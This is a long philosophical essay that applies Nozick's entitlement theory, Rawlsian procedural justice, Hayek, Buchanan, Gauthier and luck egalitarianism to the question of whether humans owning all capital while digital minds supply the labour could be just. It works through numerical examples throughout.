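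Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, makes a similar point about ownership itself. Suppose nobody's title extends to more than 150% of the average holding, and any excess belongs to the king. Fans can still pay Chamberlain, but they cannot give him a stronger title than they had. In the compute example the average is 10, so the owner could keep 15 and the other 95 would belong to the king, without anyone having interfered with a voluntary transfer. Nozick assumes that people begin with full ownership, which the Chamberlain story does not establish.

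Vallentyne also notes that private property requires constant interference too, since somebody must stop people from using what they do not own. And some patterns require very little interference to maintain. In the model economy, for example, guaranteeing every digital mind 0.1 would require no transfers until there were more than 10,000 of them.

### Being entitled to what one did not deserve

In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick grants that people may not deserve their natural abilities, which Rawls had called arbitrary from a moral point of view, but asks why that should count against what they earn with them. The same question applies to the argument that neither humans nor digital minds can be entitled to what follows from their starting points, because neither earned them.

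Nozick sees no reason to presume that holdings should be equal unless there is a moral reason for them to differ. Someone who chooses one cinema over the one next door does not have to justify treating the two owners differently. Governments may have to justify unequal treatment, but most holdings result from many separate choices by people who were entitled to make them.

Nozick denies that people can deserve something only if they also deserve whatever they used to get it, so that "the foundations underlying desert are themselves deserved, all the way down". For example, a painter may have a right to a painting without having earned the talent to paint it. Nozick concludes that people are entitled to their abilities, and to whatever comes from them by legitimate means, even if it is arbitrary that they have those abilities.

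Nozick also distinguishes two senses of "arbitrary". A fact may be arbitrary because there is no moral reason for it to be as it is, or because it has no moral consequences. Which sperm fertilises an egg is arbitrary in the first sense, but the person who results still matters. Similarly, a digital mind would matter no less if its creator chose its design on a whim.

Nozick seems right that an arbitrary origin does not by itself make a holding unjust, but it does not make the holding just either. His argument is more persuasive about abilities than about capital, because taking away a person's talents would require interfering with their body or mind, whereas land can change hands without anyone touching the owner.

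Nozick justifies inheritance by the rights of the giver. He complains that other theories address whether heirs should receive a fortune but ignore whether parents may give one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick* explains that, on his view, a billionaire's idle son is entitled to the family fortune if his parents were entitled to it and wanted him to have it. Human heirs could likewise keep their machines, and digital minds whose creators gave them nothing could not complain that the heirs had treated them unjustly.

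### The theory would protect rich digital minds too

The same rules would apply if digital minds became richer than humans. Suppose the 100 minds save part of their wages for years and buy 300 of the 400 units of capital from humans who prefer to spend. Each mind then earns a wage of 1 and a return of 0.75, or 1.75 in all. Each human has one unit of capital left and an income of 0.25. A human who sold that last unit would have only work to live on.

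If nobody cheated, then under Nozick's principles those humans would have no claim to a share of what the minds earned. The minds could choose to help them, but a government could not justly tax the minds for that purpose. A person who accepts entitlement theory because it protects human wealth today should be prepared to accept this result too.

Nozick argues that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor", because taking the pay for five hours' work is like making the worker do five hours for somebody else. This is his best-known remark about tax, and it fits the minds better than the humans, because only the minds work in the original model economy. A tax on their wages to support idle humans would clearly be what Nozick condemns, while a tax on the return to capital would not take the pay for anyone's work. Nozick objects to both taxes, but his objection to the capital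 tax depends on the owners being entitled to their capital. This application to digital minds, like the previous example, is an inference from Nozick's principles.

### Minds that arrive after the shares are fixed

Cohen also objected to the Chamberlain story on the grounds that a bargain between two parties can harm third parties, including people not yet born, because the value of a share depends on what other people hold. In the compute example, the other 99 humans still have 10 units each, but they must now bid for scarce goods against someone with 110. The harm could be much greater in the model economy. Each contract between a firm and a newly created mind may be voluntary, but together these contracts cut the wages of the first 100 minds by nine-tenths.

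Nozick touches on the possibility that voluntary trade makes others worse off, although Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) says he does not address it. In a footnote to *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, he asks whether a transfer might change a third party's options, and replies by asking what would be different if the two parties had each used their own holdings to the same effect. A defender could add that nobody is entitled to a particular wage, just as a shopkeeper has no right to keep customers when a rival opens next door.

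This answer is reasonable for the first 100 minds, who had something when the bargaining began, but poor for a mind created later. Nozick argues that third parties have no complaint because each "already has his legitimate share". A mind that did not yet exist had no share, so the argument applies to it only if its legitimate share was nothing, which is the point in dispute. As Julian Sanchez (2011) observes, someone who thinks that justice gives people shares of social wealth rather than particular possessions will hold that each new child is entitled to a share.

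Cohen also questioned whether just steps always preserve justice. Suppose a rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, where the neighbour honestly mistakes it for one lost long ago. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the neighbour does not own the pin. Mack replies that Cohen misreads the theory. For Nozick, a step is just only if it is the kind of act that confers title, such as an informed and voluntary exchange. The pin's accidental roll into the kitchen is not such an act.

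The reply deals with the rolling pin example, and it could also be used against Cohen's worry about the unborn. If every transfer conferred a good title, the critic has to say which step went wrong. The critic could answer that no step did, but that the first distribution was just only among the people alive to receive it.

Some theories fix everyone's starting share and then leave people alone. Vallentyne calls these "starting-gate" theories and points out that the Chamberlain argument has no force against them. An egalitarian could even give Chamberlain less land at the start to offset his talent, then let him keep whatever he earned. Steiner, who mocked patterned theories, himself defends a version of libertarianism in which everyone may claim an equal share of natural resources.

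This would combine equal starts with free exchange if the population were fixed, but digital minds keep arriving. If 100 more appeared in the compute example before anybody had traded, an equal start for all 300 beings would give each of them 6.67, and the first 200 would have to give up a third of what they had. Vallentyne notes a related problem for humans, since unrestricted gifts and bequests upset the equal starts of later generations. A society that wanted equal starts for digital minds would have to reassign property every time someone created more of them, so starting-gate theories would involve much of the interference they were supposed to avoid.

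### How anyone comes to own anything in the first place

Whether present holdings are just therefore depends on how the first owners got their property. Nozick calls the principle of acquisition a "complicated truth" and does not attempt to formulate it. John Locke proposed that people come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them. Nozick asks whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea gains the sea or just loses the juice, and whether an astronaut who clears a plot on Mars owns the plot or the planet.

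There is also a more basic difficulty: when someone picks an unowned apple, everyone else acquires a duty to leave it alone without being asked. The seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf doubted that merely seizing a thing could create such a duty without others' consent. It is also puzzling that the same act has no such effect later. A digital mind that cultivates a field in 2040 may do just what the field's first farmer did, but it gains no title to the field.

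Van der Vossen (2009), in *What counts as original appropriation?*, accepts that these objections defeat the usual version of the theory, in which a special act both justifies ownership and determines who owns what. Van der Vossen instead justifies the practice of property with a general argument, for instance that it encourages people to use resources productively, and uses acts of appropriation only to determine who owns what.

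If productive use justifies property, the natural way to acquire something is to put it to productive use. This also resolves the puzzle about timing, because letting newcomers take over cultivated fields would discourage cultivation. Van der Vossen allows for new kinds of property and new ways of acquiring it. One court recognised rights in a sunken treasure that the finders had reached only with remote video cameras, and called this "telepossession". Minds without bodies might acquire unowned things in space by similar means, if they could pay for the equipment.

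The defence seems successful, but it changes what an entitlement theorist can claim. If property is just because of what the practice does for people, then it should presumably serve digital minds with moral status too. A practice that made 100 humans rich and gave 10,000 minds only the electricity they needed to run would be harder to justify than one that served both groups. Van der Vossen accepts that a theory's rationale can limit the rights it supports, and that a different rationale might favour giving up historical entitlement altogether. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron goes further and holds that early titles were always provisional and lapse once a society can distribute things more fairly.

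### Repairing past injustice

Even a perfect principle of acquisition would not make most actual fortunes just, because people did not follow it. Mack writes that the history of almost all existing holdings includes plunder, enslavement, fraud and the like. Nozick offers the principle of rectification for these cases, but mostly asks questions about it. He asks what beneficiaries owe to people who are worse off than they would have been without the injustice, whether it matters if both groups are only descendants of those involved, and how far back one must go.

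Someone who grabbed a neighbour's goat yesterday must simply give it back. Correcting a wrong done two centuries ago would require working out what would have happened without it, which nobody can do in any detail. Mack suggests that any acceptable doctrine would give claims only to current victims and only against current beneficiaries, and that people should perhaps leave past wrongs uncorrected when they lack the necessary information.

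*Anarchy, State and Utopia* considers a rougher remedy. Suppose that victims of injustice generally do worse than they otherwise would have, and that the worst-off group is the most likely to contain victims of the gravest injustices or their descendants. Then a society might approximate rectification by making its worst-off group as well off as possible. This is very close to Rawls's difference principle, which Nozick otherwise rejects. Nozick says the example may be implausible, but that every society needs to ask which workable rule would best correct the injustices in its own history.

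Nozick's admirers often overlook his point that, without a full account of rectification, nobody can use entitlement theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that no past injustice could justify it. Nozick thinks it would go too far to introduce socialism "as the punishment for our sins", but allows that past injustices may be grave enough to require a more extensive state for a time. So entitlement theory shows what history the humans in this case would need in order to be entitled to their capital, but not that they have that history.

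### Whether a new mind can be a victim of old wrongs

It is less clear that digital minds would gain anything from rectification. Nozick's test compares a victim's position with what it would have been without the injustice. A mind created in 2040 probably would not have existed if the history of land and industry had been very different, so the injustice may not have left it worse off. Many descendants of human victims face the same problem, but they can claim what their family would have passed down, such as a farm stolen from their great-grandparents. A wholly new mind has no family from which to inherit such a claim.

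The rough remedy would also go wrong. If capital in the model economy follows the actual distribution of wealth, the poorest humans are worse off than the minds when there are 100 minds. A rule that favours the worst-off group would help those humans, some of whom probably do descend from people who lost land or liberty. With 10,000 minds, the minds are the worst off, so the same rule would direct money to beings with no ancestors. There may be reasons to help such minds, but rectification does not seem to be one of them.

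Old injustices could also matter to a new mind by leaving property without a rightful owner. Under Nozick's principles, only the victim, or someone with a claim through the victim, is entitled to a stolen thing. If a piece of land has a long history of theft and no living person has such a claim, its present holder has no good title, and perhaps nobody does. A digital mind could not demand the land as compensation, but the holder could not appeal to entitlement theory to keep it either. Deciding who should own the land would require some other principle, and equal division would be an obvious candidate.

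A digital mind can also be wronged itself. If creators put self-owning minds to work without their consent before the law recognised them, those minds would have ordinary claims to compensation. Digital victims may be easier to compensate than human ones, because someone can store a mind and restart it after the wrong is discovered. If a creator copies a wronged mind, each copy may have some claim to what the original was owed, though it is unclear whether the copies would have to divide that compensation.

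Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, tentatively suggest that early AI systems may be owed compensation. Misaligned systems, whose aims conflict with what their developers intended, may be owed it for the restrictions people placed on them for public safety, and aligned systems for the great benefits they confer on others. Bostrom and Shulman think the case is strongest where payment can wait until intense safety measures are no longer needed, and they propose preserving copies of early systems so that they can be compensated then.

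Entitlement theory supports the claim about restrictions better than the claim about benefits. Mack explains that Nozick, in arguing for a minimal state, holds that people who forbid others to do something only because it might cause harm must compensate them for the resulting disadvantage. A confined system that had done nothing wrong could appeal to that principle if it had the same rights as a person. But Nozick has no principle that entitles someone to payment merely for being useful. A mind that freely agreed to work for 0.1 would be owed only 0.1, even if its work cured a disease.

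Rectification can also count against the owners of AI capital when the wrong is recent. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued the developer of the Claude models for copying their books. A federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training the models on the books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. That September Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, but the authors received no share in the models. The claimants were alive and the company still existed, so the parties needed no theory about the distant past.

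A dispute of this kind would be harder to settle if the model were a mind that owned itself. Nozick's argument that people are entitled to their abilities assumes that having those abilities violates nobody else's rights. That assumption is safe for a child's musical talent, but less safe for the writing ability of a mind that learned from stolen books. The wrong would be its creator's, and it would be odd to hold a new mind liable for something done before it existed. It also seems unfair for digital minds to inherit liability for past wrongs if they cannot inherit the claims of past victims.

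## Pure procedural justice: fair rules make the result fair

Entitlement theory judges a fortune by tracing how it came about, but nobody can fully trace most actual fortunes. John Rawls also thought that the process behind a distribution could make it just, but he judged the whole system of rules instead of the history of each holding. On this view, inequality between humans and digital minds could be just if both had followed fair rules under fair conditions, even if nobody knew how the property was first acquired.

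### Cakes, trials and bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes three ways a procedure can lead to a just result. In perfect procedural justice, people know in advance what a just result would be and have a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, if several people want to divide a cake equally, they can have one person cut it and take the last piece. The cutter will make the slices equal, because any other division would leave the cutter with a smaller slice.

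A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It too has an independent standard, which is that a court should convict people only if they are guilty, but no rules of evidence can guarantee that result. Even if everybody follows the rules, an innocent person may go to prison.

Pure procedural justice applies when there is no independent standard for the right result. Suppose some people make a series of fair bets, meaning that each bet has an expected gain of zero, everyone bets voluntarily and nobody cheats. Nobody could have said beforehand which distribution of the money would be right, but whatever distribution results is fair, or at least not unfair.

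A procedure makes its result fair only if the procedure is fair and people actually followed it. For Rawls, a fair procedure also requires that people enter it under fair circumstances. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so that possibility alone does not justify a distribution. Nozick similarly argued that a thief is not entitled to stolen money just because the victims could have given it to him.

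The betting example also shows how much the result depends on what people bring. Each bet has an expected gain of zero, so players can expect to leave with what they brought. Someone who brings nothing cannot bet and leaves with nothing. Digital minds can at least sell their labour, but if humans bring four units of capital each and the minds bring none, the fairness of later dealings will not close the gap. This is an inference from Rawls's example, which does not cover players with no money.

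### Why Rawls thinks a free market is not enough

Tomasi notes in *Free Market Fairness* that some libertarians are willing to call any outcome of market procedures "distributively just". Rawls calls a view of this kind the system of natural liberty. It holds that if markets are competitive and everyone has the same legal right to apply for any position, the resulting distribution is just, whatever it is. The model economy fits these conditions well, since a digital mind may take any job and buy any machine it can afford.

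Rawls accepts that the system of natural liberty contains an important element of pure procedural justice. But the outcome depends on the starting distribution, so anyone who accepts the outcome as just must also accept whatever determined that distribution. Under natural liberty, the starting distribution reflects the accumulated effects of talent, family background, accident and good fortune. Rawls thinks the system's most obvious injustice is that it lets such arbitrary factors influence people's shares.

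One remedy would be to equalise schooling and limit large fortunes, so that people with the same ability and willingness to work have the same prospects whatever their class. Rawls considers this an improvement, but it still lets natural talent determine who gets what, and talent is as arbitrary as inherited wealth, so anyone troubled by one should be troubled by the other. This matters for humans too, because a society that removed only the advantages of ownership might leave them far behind more able digital minds. Rawls's own solution, the difference principle, covers both kinds of advantage.

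Nozick's reply that people can be entitled to things they did not deserve is weaker here than it seems, because Rawls agrees that people may keep what the rules promised them. They disagree about which rules to have. Rawls would choose them by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own place in society. He calls this imagined situation the original position, and says that his remarks about arbitrariness only prepare the way for it.

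Rawls therefore requires what he later called background justice, meaning fair institutions and starting conditions within which people can trade as they like. A just start is not enough, because honest dealings can slowly destroy the conditions that made them fair. If two players with 10 coins each keep betting one coin on a fair toss, eventually one will hold all 20. Neither has cheated, but a third player who arrives then will have only one person to deal with.

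Rawls compared background rules to the draft in professional basketball, where the weakest teams get the first choice of new players. The draft keeps the teams evenly matched from one season to the next without anyone interfering during a game. In *A Theory of Justice*, taxes and limits on inheritance similarly serve to break up concentrations of wealth that threaten political liberty and equal opportunity, rather than to raise revenue. Rawls holds that unequal inherited wealth is no more inherently unjust than unequal inherited intelligence, and is permissible if it benefits the least fortunate and leaves liberty and opportunity intact. He admits that where to set the limit is partly a matter of "good sense, and plain hunch".

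The model economy is clearly beyond any such limit. Rawls assumes that no fairly small group controls most productive resources, but with 10,000 digital minds, the humans who own everything are 1% of the population. Inheritance taxes might also be too slow to help. They take effect only when owners die, which may be long after the minds have multiplied, and a firm that owns compute can last indefinitely.

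The background institutions also include a guaranteed minimum, which Rawls would rather pay for through transfers than impose on employers as a minimum wage. In the model economy, where 10,000 minds earn 0.1 each, a legal minimum wage of 0.15 would lead firms to employ only about 4,400 of them. The other 5,600 would have no income and could not pay for their electricity. A 50% tax on the return to capital would instead raise 500, enough to bring all 10,000 minds up to 0.15, and nobody would lose a job. This assumes, as before, that the stock of capital is fixed.

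Rawls says that the outcome of fair rules is just "at least so long as it is within a certain range". Anderson, in *How Should Egalitarians Cope with Market Risks?*, distinguishes rules about acceptable procedures, rules about the acceptable range of outcomes, and rules about which individuals should get what. Rawls's theory uses the first two and avoids the third. Under his theory, no particular digital mind has a claim to a particular income, but a system that leaves all new minds at subsistence while their work makes others rich would probably fall outside the acceptable range.

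### Hayek and results that nobody intended

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought it a mistake to call market shares either just or unjust. Markets and languages are examples of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* describes as orderly structures that come from many people's actions but not from anyone's design. Hayek thought only conduct can be just or unjust, so a seller who loses customers to an honest rival has not suffered an injustice the way a cheated customer has.

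Hayek did not think that markets reward merit. In a passage quoted in *Hayek on Social Justice*, he admits that what people get from markets would often be very unjust if somebody had deliberately handed it out. But he argues that nobody intended or foresaw what particular people would get, and that societies kept market institutions because they improved the prospects of all or most. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* explains that no person or group is directly responsible, so people who do badly have nobody to blame.

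This view rests on an argument about freedom. If individuals may act on their own moral beliefs, they cannot also have a duty to make their actions add up to some ideal distribution. Hayek concludes in *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976) that freedom is "inseparable from rewards which often have no connection with merit", a line DBx calls profound in *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2019). Hayek would say that the word "just" no more applies to a digital mind's wage of 0.1 than to a poor harvest. He was still willing to let governments guarantee a minimum income outside the market.

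This defence works less well for digital minds than for humans, because a digital mind's creator chooses its starting position and knows that it will own nothing. Hayek's reason for withholding judgement therefore does not apply to the starting position. It may still apply to the wage, since one creator among thousands cannot set the wage, just as one farmer cannot set the price of wheat.

The wage is beyond anyone's control only if there are many creators. Suppose one company owned all 400 units of capital and created all the minds. It could easily foresee that each new batch would lower the minds' wage and raise its own income. The low wage would then be much more like a deliberate allocation, which Hayek agreed could be very unjust.

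A follower of Hayek could reply that giving a being nothing is not the same as wronging it, and that poor people do nothing unjust by having children. This is reasonable, but it concerns the creator's conduct, and Hayek always considered the conduct of an identifiable person a proper subject for justice. His argument therefore rules out complaints about the market's distribution, but not about what the creator did. The comparison with parents is also imperfect, because parents seldom profit from their child's poverty, whereas a creator who rents out machines may earn more when minds are plentiful and cheap.

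Pure procedural justice does not shield the rules themselves from criticism. The Mercatus Center's *Is Social Justice a Mirage?* (2019) points out that a thorough critique of social justice must address the claim that rules can be unjust when they predictably favour some players. Rules that give full and permanent ownership to whoever arrives first predictably favour humans over digital minds, and a legislature could change them.

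According to Econlib's *Social Justice as a Tribal Remainder*, Hayek thought rules should improve the opportunities of "any unknown person picked at random". In a society of 100 humans and 10,000 digital minds, that person would be digital about 99 times out of 100. Markets might still meet Hayek's standard, since the digital minds could well do worse under central planning. But inheritance rules that keep all the capital in human families would be harder to defend.

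### Buchanan and the accident of birth

The American economist James Buchanan shared Hayek's liking for markets but did not trust rules merely because they had evolved. "Evolution may produce social dilemma as readily as social paradise," he wrote in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). As Vanberg (2014) explains, Hayek's liberalism focuses on people's freedom in their private dealings, while Buchanan held that people must also be free to join their fellow citizens in choosing the rules they live under.

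Buchanan used a card game to explain how people might agree on such rules. Before the deal, nobody knows who will get the good cards, so the players can discuss which rules would be fair without each favouring rules that suit a particular hand. In *Rules and Justice*, Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan argue that talk of justice is meaningless without reference to some kind of rules.

The essay "Rules for a Fair Game", in Buchanan's 1986 collection *Liberty, Market and State*, applies this idea to incomes. People's incomes depend on their choices, luck, effort and birth. Buchanan accepts the first three, since a game can be fair even if some players try harder, take bigger risks or draw better cards. He treats birth differently because it gives some players an advantage before the game begins.

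A digital mind has an extreme form of this complaint. It enters a market where others have been trading for centuries, under rules it had no part in making, and it has no capital.

Niskanen (1986), in *A Constitutional Approach to Taxes and Transfers*, gives a numerical example of choosing rules under uncertainty. Suppose people do not yet know whether they will receive $12,000 or $48,000 a year, each equally likely, and the value of an income to them is proportional to its square root. They would prefer any certain income above $27,000 to this gamble, although the gamble pays $30,000 on average. So they would agree in advance to share their incomes, and would give up as much as $3,000 a year for a system that did this.

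The same calculation applies to the model economy with 10,000 minds. Someone with an equal chance of being any of its 10,100 members would have roughly a 1% chance of receiving 10 and a 99% chance of 0.1. By Niskanen's formula, that gamble is worth the same as receiving 0.12 for certain, while equal sharing would give everyone about 0.2. The result holds only if sharing does not reduce output.

That condition matters to Niskanen, whose first example treats all income as "manna" that arrives without effort. When people have to work for their income, they agree to smaller transfers, and Niskanen thinks that under realistic conditions they might authorise none. But he regards an inheritance as closer to manna than most wealth, and so better to tax, though he cautions that some heirs earn their legacy by looking after the person who leaves it. On this view, humans' income from machines they inherited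 would be a natural candidate for taxation.

Buchanan's account of how a society should change its rules is less favourable to newcomers. Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) explains that for Buchanan there are "starting positions but no Original Position". People negotiate from their current positions, as in any other exchange, and everyone must agree to a change. The 100 humans could therefore veto any reform that would leave them worse off. The minds would have to offer something in return, perhaps a promise to respect human property, which is close to the bargain Assadi recommends.

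Who takes part in the agreement also matters. African Americans were about a fifth of the population when the United States adopted its constitution, and nobody represented them at the convention. By Buchanan's standard, the agreement was not unanimous, however many delegates signed it. An economic constitution that humans settled before admitting digital minds would have the same defect.

### Gauthier and the market without morality

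In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier describes a perfectly competitive market as a morally free zone. On his account, morality consists of constraints that people accept because everyone does better when all observe them. In a perfect market, nobody could gain from such constraints without someone else losing, so they would serve no purpose.

But this holds only if people's initial endowments are legitimate, and the market cannot make them legitimate. Gauthier tests them with a version of the Lockean proviso, which forbids people to make themselves better off by making others worse off. Endowments gained by force or fraud clearly fail this test. It is harder to say whether humans' ownership of nearly everything also fails, because that depends on what position the digital minds would otherwise have been in, and they did not exist when humans acquired the property.

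Even legitimate owners may not be entitled to everything the market pays them. Gauthier defines rent as the part of a payment above what is needed to get someone to supply a thing. An ice hockey star, for example, might earn a fortune but be willing to play for much less. Gauthier treats the difference as a benefit of social cooperation that society may share out, because the star would play just as much without it.

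In the model economy, everything the humans receive is rent in this sense, because the stock of capital is fixed and they would lease it for very little rather than leave it idle. The first 100 minds also receive some rent, because each earns 1 and needs only 0.1 to run, but the 10,000 minds receive none. So Gauthier's theory, which sounds like a defence of the market, could support taxing almost everything the owners gain as more minds arrive.

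### Whether digital minds count as parties

All these theories except Hayek's rest on some kind of agreement, so it matters whether a digital mind's agreement is needed. Rawls sees society as a cooperative venture for mutual advantage and says that the first problem of justice concerns its full and active participants. Digital minds that supply all the labour would seem to qualify, and their claim looks better than that of the humans, who contribute only by letting others use what they own. An obsolete mind that could find no work would be a harder case, but so would an idle human with no capital.

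Rawls also holds that if basic rights depend on fixed characteristics such as sex or race, those characteristics define starting places. Unequal rights are justified only if they benefit the people with fewer rights and those people could accept them. The same test should apply to a law that gave humans and digital minds different rights, though Rawls did not consider such minds.

Agreements that reflect bargaining power are less reliable. Suppose that the 10,000 minds and the 100 humans negotiate as two groups. Neither group can produce anything without the other, and together they have 1,000 to divide after running costs. Gauthier's theory of bargaining recommends, roughly, that each side give up half of what it might have claimed, so each mind ends up with 0.15 and each human with 5. But a mind that bargains alone has no bargaining power, because it adds just enough to output to cover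 its own running costs.

The group would also be weak if humans could replace its members. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) observes that someone who deletes a digital mind can immediately put a fully grown one in its place. A strike would give the minds little leverage if the owner could replace them the same day. Self-ownership would prevent the owner from deleting the strikers, but perhaps not from refusing to rent them a processor. A mind also cannot bargain before it exists, and Gauthier accepted that the unborn, like animals, fall outside a morality of mutual advantage.

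Shulman and Bostrom note that a contract weighted by bargaining power would at least stop super-beneficiaries from claiming nearly everything on the ground that they benefit most. But they warn that it comes close to "might makes right" and gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of bargaining power. Humans have a selfish reason to share this worry, because if digital minds someday control most of the capital, humans may have nothing to offer and could be underpaid under the same theory that had let them underpay the minds. Rawls's original position avoids the problem, because people who do not know which side they are on cannot exploit their strength.

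### What a fair start would require

Hayek would require the least. Digital minds would need the same rights as everybody else to own property, make contracts and go to court, which would rule out a clause like Ohio's proposed ban on AI ownership. They would have no claim to an equal share of capital. A creator might still owe something to a mind it had deliberately made destitute, but that obligation would come from the creator's conduct, not from how society distributes wealth.

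On Gauthier's view, the humans would first have to show that their holdings pass the proviso, and then share the rent. Buchanan's complaint about birth suggests a more direct remedy, similar to the public schools and bequest taxes that human societies use to try to offset the inequalities of birth. A digital mind may arrive fully trained, but it lacks capital, so the nearest equivalent would be a grant at creation, along with a vote on the rules.

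Rawls would require the most, because the start has to stay fair as new players arrive. Capital could be widely held or publicly owned. Rawls points out that prices have two separate functions, guiding how resources are used and distributing income. A high rent on machines leads firms to use them carefully, whether the money goes to private owners or to everybody. With 10,000 minds, dividing the rent equally would give each human and each mind about 0.1. Wages would bring each mind's income to 0.2, and a human who wanted as much could take a job.

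As with starting-gate theories, the government would have to keep revising the shares as the population grew. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if minds multiply until wages fall to subsistence, their claims on transfers become "effectively insatiable". Rawls wrote for a society that people enter only by being born, and where nobody sets the birth rate for profit. To keep background conditions fair in a society with digital minds, a government would probably have to regulate how many of them people create as well as how much people inherit.

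## Luck egalitarianism: unchosen disadvantages call for compensation

Rawls used the arbitrariness of people's starting points mainly to show that a free market is not enough for justice, but some later philosophers built whole theories around this arbitrariness. Luck egalitarianism is the view that inequalities due to unchosen circumstances are unjust, while inequalities due to choice need not be. According to Arneson (1999), people's prospects in the ideal luck egalitarian society differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct. A new digital mind has not yet chosen anything, so on this view it seems unjust for it to start with less than a human, even if nobody stole anything and the rules of trade are fair.

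Three philosophers did most to develop the view. In a two-part 1981 article, Ronald Dworkin argued that justice requires equal resources. In 1989, Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare instead, and G. A. Cohen proposed equal access to advantage, a mixture of resources, abilities and opportunities for welfare. All three wrote about humans, so applying their theories to digital minds is mostly inference.

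The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, a critic who named the view, says in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999) that luck egalitarians want to compensate people for undeserved misfortunes, and to take the money only from the undeserved part of other people's good fortune. That part includes unimproved land and natural resources. Suppose that 300 of the 400 units of capital in the model economy are land and inheritances, and that the owners of the other 100 saved up to build them. With 10,000 minds, each unit earns 2.5, so 750 of the owners' 1,000 would clearly be available for compensation.

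### Brute luck and option luck

The other 250 are harder to classify. Dworkin defined option luck as "how deliberate and calculated gambles turn out", and brute luck as how other risks turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* gives going blind from a genetic condition as an example of bad brute luck, and buying a winning lottery ticket as an example of good option luck. Insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. If a person could have bought suitable cover against blindness but decided not to, the resulting poverty is at least partly bad option luck.

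Suppose one of the first 100 minds uses its savings to buy a machine, while another spends everything on entertainment. Once there are 10,000 minds, the saver has an income of 2.6 and the spender has 0.1. If both could have foreseen the fall in wages, Dworkin would let this difference stand. A mind that arrives when the wage is already 0.1 has the same income as the spender but never had a chance to save, so only the latecomer has a claim to compensation.

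The same reasoning applies to humans who built their own machines. Someone who built one when there were 100 minds now receives ten times the original return. If the owner bet on a boom in digital minds, the gain is option luck. If the boom surprised the owner, most of the gain is good brute luck, and others may claim a share of it.

Even a deliberate bet does not fully justify the gain, because people with nothing to stake could not have made it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some luck egalitarians think choice can justify only a little inequality, since people who are fully responsible for their choices may have had very different options. In its example, a farmer can take a 75% risk of losing the crop to cold or a 70% risk of losing it to floods. Either loss follows from the farmer's choice, but it is mostly brute luck because the choice made so little difference to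 the risk. A digital mind that must rent a processor from one of two equally unreliable owners is in much the same position.

Some philosophers go further and treat all luck alike. A gambler chooses to bet but does not choose to lose, so on this view inequalities from gambling are as unjust as inequalities from birth. Dworkin replies that people who want a safer life must give up the chance of winning, and that making winners pay for others' losses would be unfair.

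It is also unclear how much of what people do is their own choice. Suppose Adam has little talent and works little, while Beatrice has plenty of talent and works hard, but each would have worked as hard as the other if their talents had been swapped. Beatrice's effort then depends on her luck in having talent, so it is hard to see why it should earn her more. Digital minds make this problem worse, because a creator may set a mind's diligence as deliberately as its skill.

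If nobody is responsible for anything with causes outside their control, every inequality is due to luck, and luck egalitarianism seems to require equal outcomes for all. Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by saying that people are responsible for actions that come from a normal ability to consider reasons, however they got that ability. By this standard, a mind that deliberates as well as a human is as responsible as a human, even if somebody designed it.

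### An auction with equal budgets

Dworkin's best-known illustration of equal resources involves shipwreck survivors who divide an uninhabited island by auction. Each survivor gets the same number of tokens to bid with. As *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains, the auctioneer keeps dividing the lots until the market clears and nobody wants to run the auction again. The result should pass the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own.

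Suppose a human and a digital mind each have 100 tokens to bid for 10 units of land and 10 of compute. The human spends 80 on land and 20 on compute, and the mind does the reverse. Together they spend 100 tokens on each good, so each unit costs 10 tokens. The human gets 8 units of land and 2 of compute, and the mind gets 2 of land and 8 of compute.

Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle for 100 tokens at these prices but preferred its own. Suppose the human's satisfaction equals land^0.8 × compute^0.2, so it spends 80% of any budget on land. The human gets 6.1 from its own bundle and would get only 2.6 from the mind's. If the mind's tastes are the mirror image, its figures are the same.

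The table compares this result with three others, assuming that each side always divides its spending in the same proportions.

| Distribution | Human's land and compute | Mind's land and compute | Pareto efficient? | Who envies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction with 100 tokens each | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 | Yes | Nobody |
| Half of everything each | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | No | Nobody |
| Auction with 180 tokens for the human and 20 for the mind | 9.7 and 6.9 | 0.3 and 3.1 | Yes | The mind |
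| Human owns everything | 10 and 10 | 0 and 0 | Yes | The mind |

When the human owns everything, the outcome is as efficient as the equal auction's, but the mind has no compute to run on and would prefer the human's bundle. The model economy resembles this case, except that the minds can sell their labour.

Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that there is no conceptual connection between the auction and the absence of envy. The table seems to support this, since nobody envies anyone when each side gets half of everything without an auction, and the mind is still envious after an auction with unequal budgets. The equal budgets make the result fair, and the auction lets people trade according to their tastes without wasting anything. So Dworkin's argument supports markets only if people start with equal budgets. Dworkin also did not want to auction off a whole society's resources.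 His point, according to the Pomona College course notes *Dworkin on equality*, was that a society needs real markets to work out what equal shares are.

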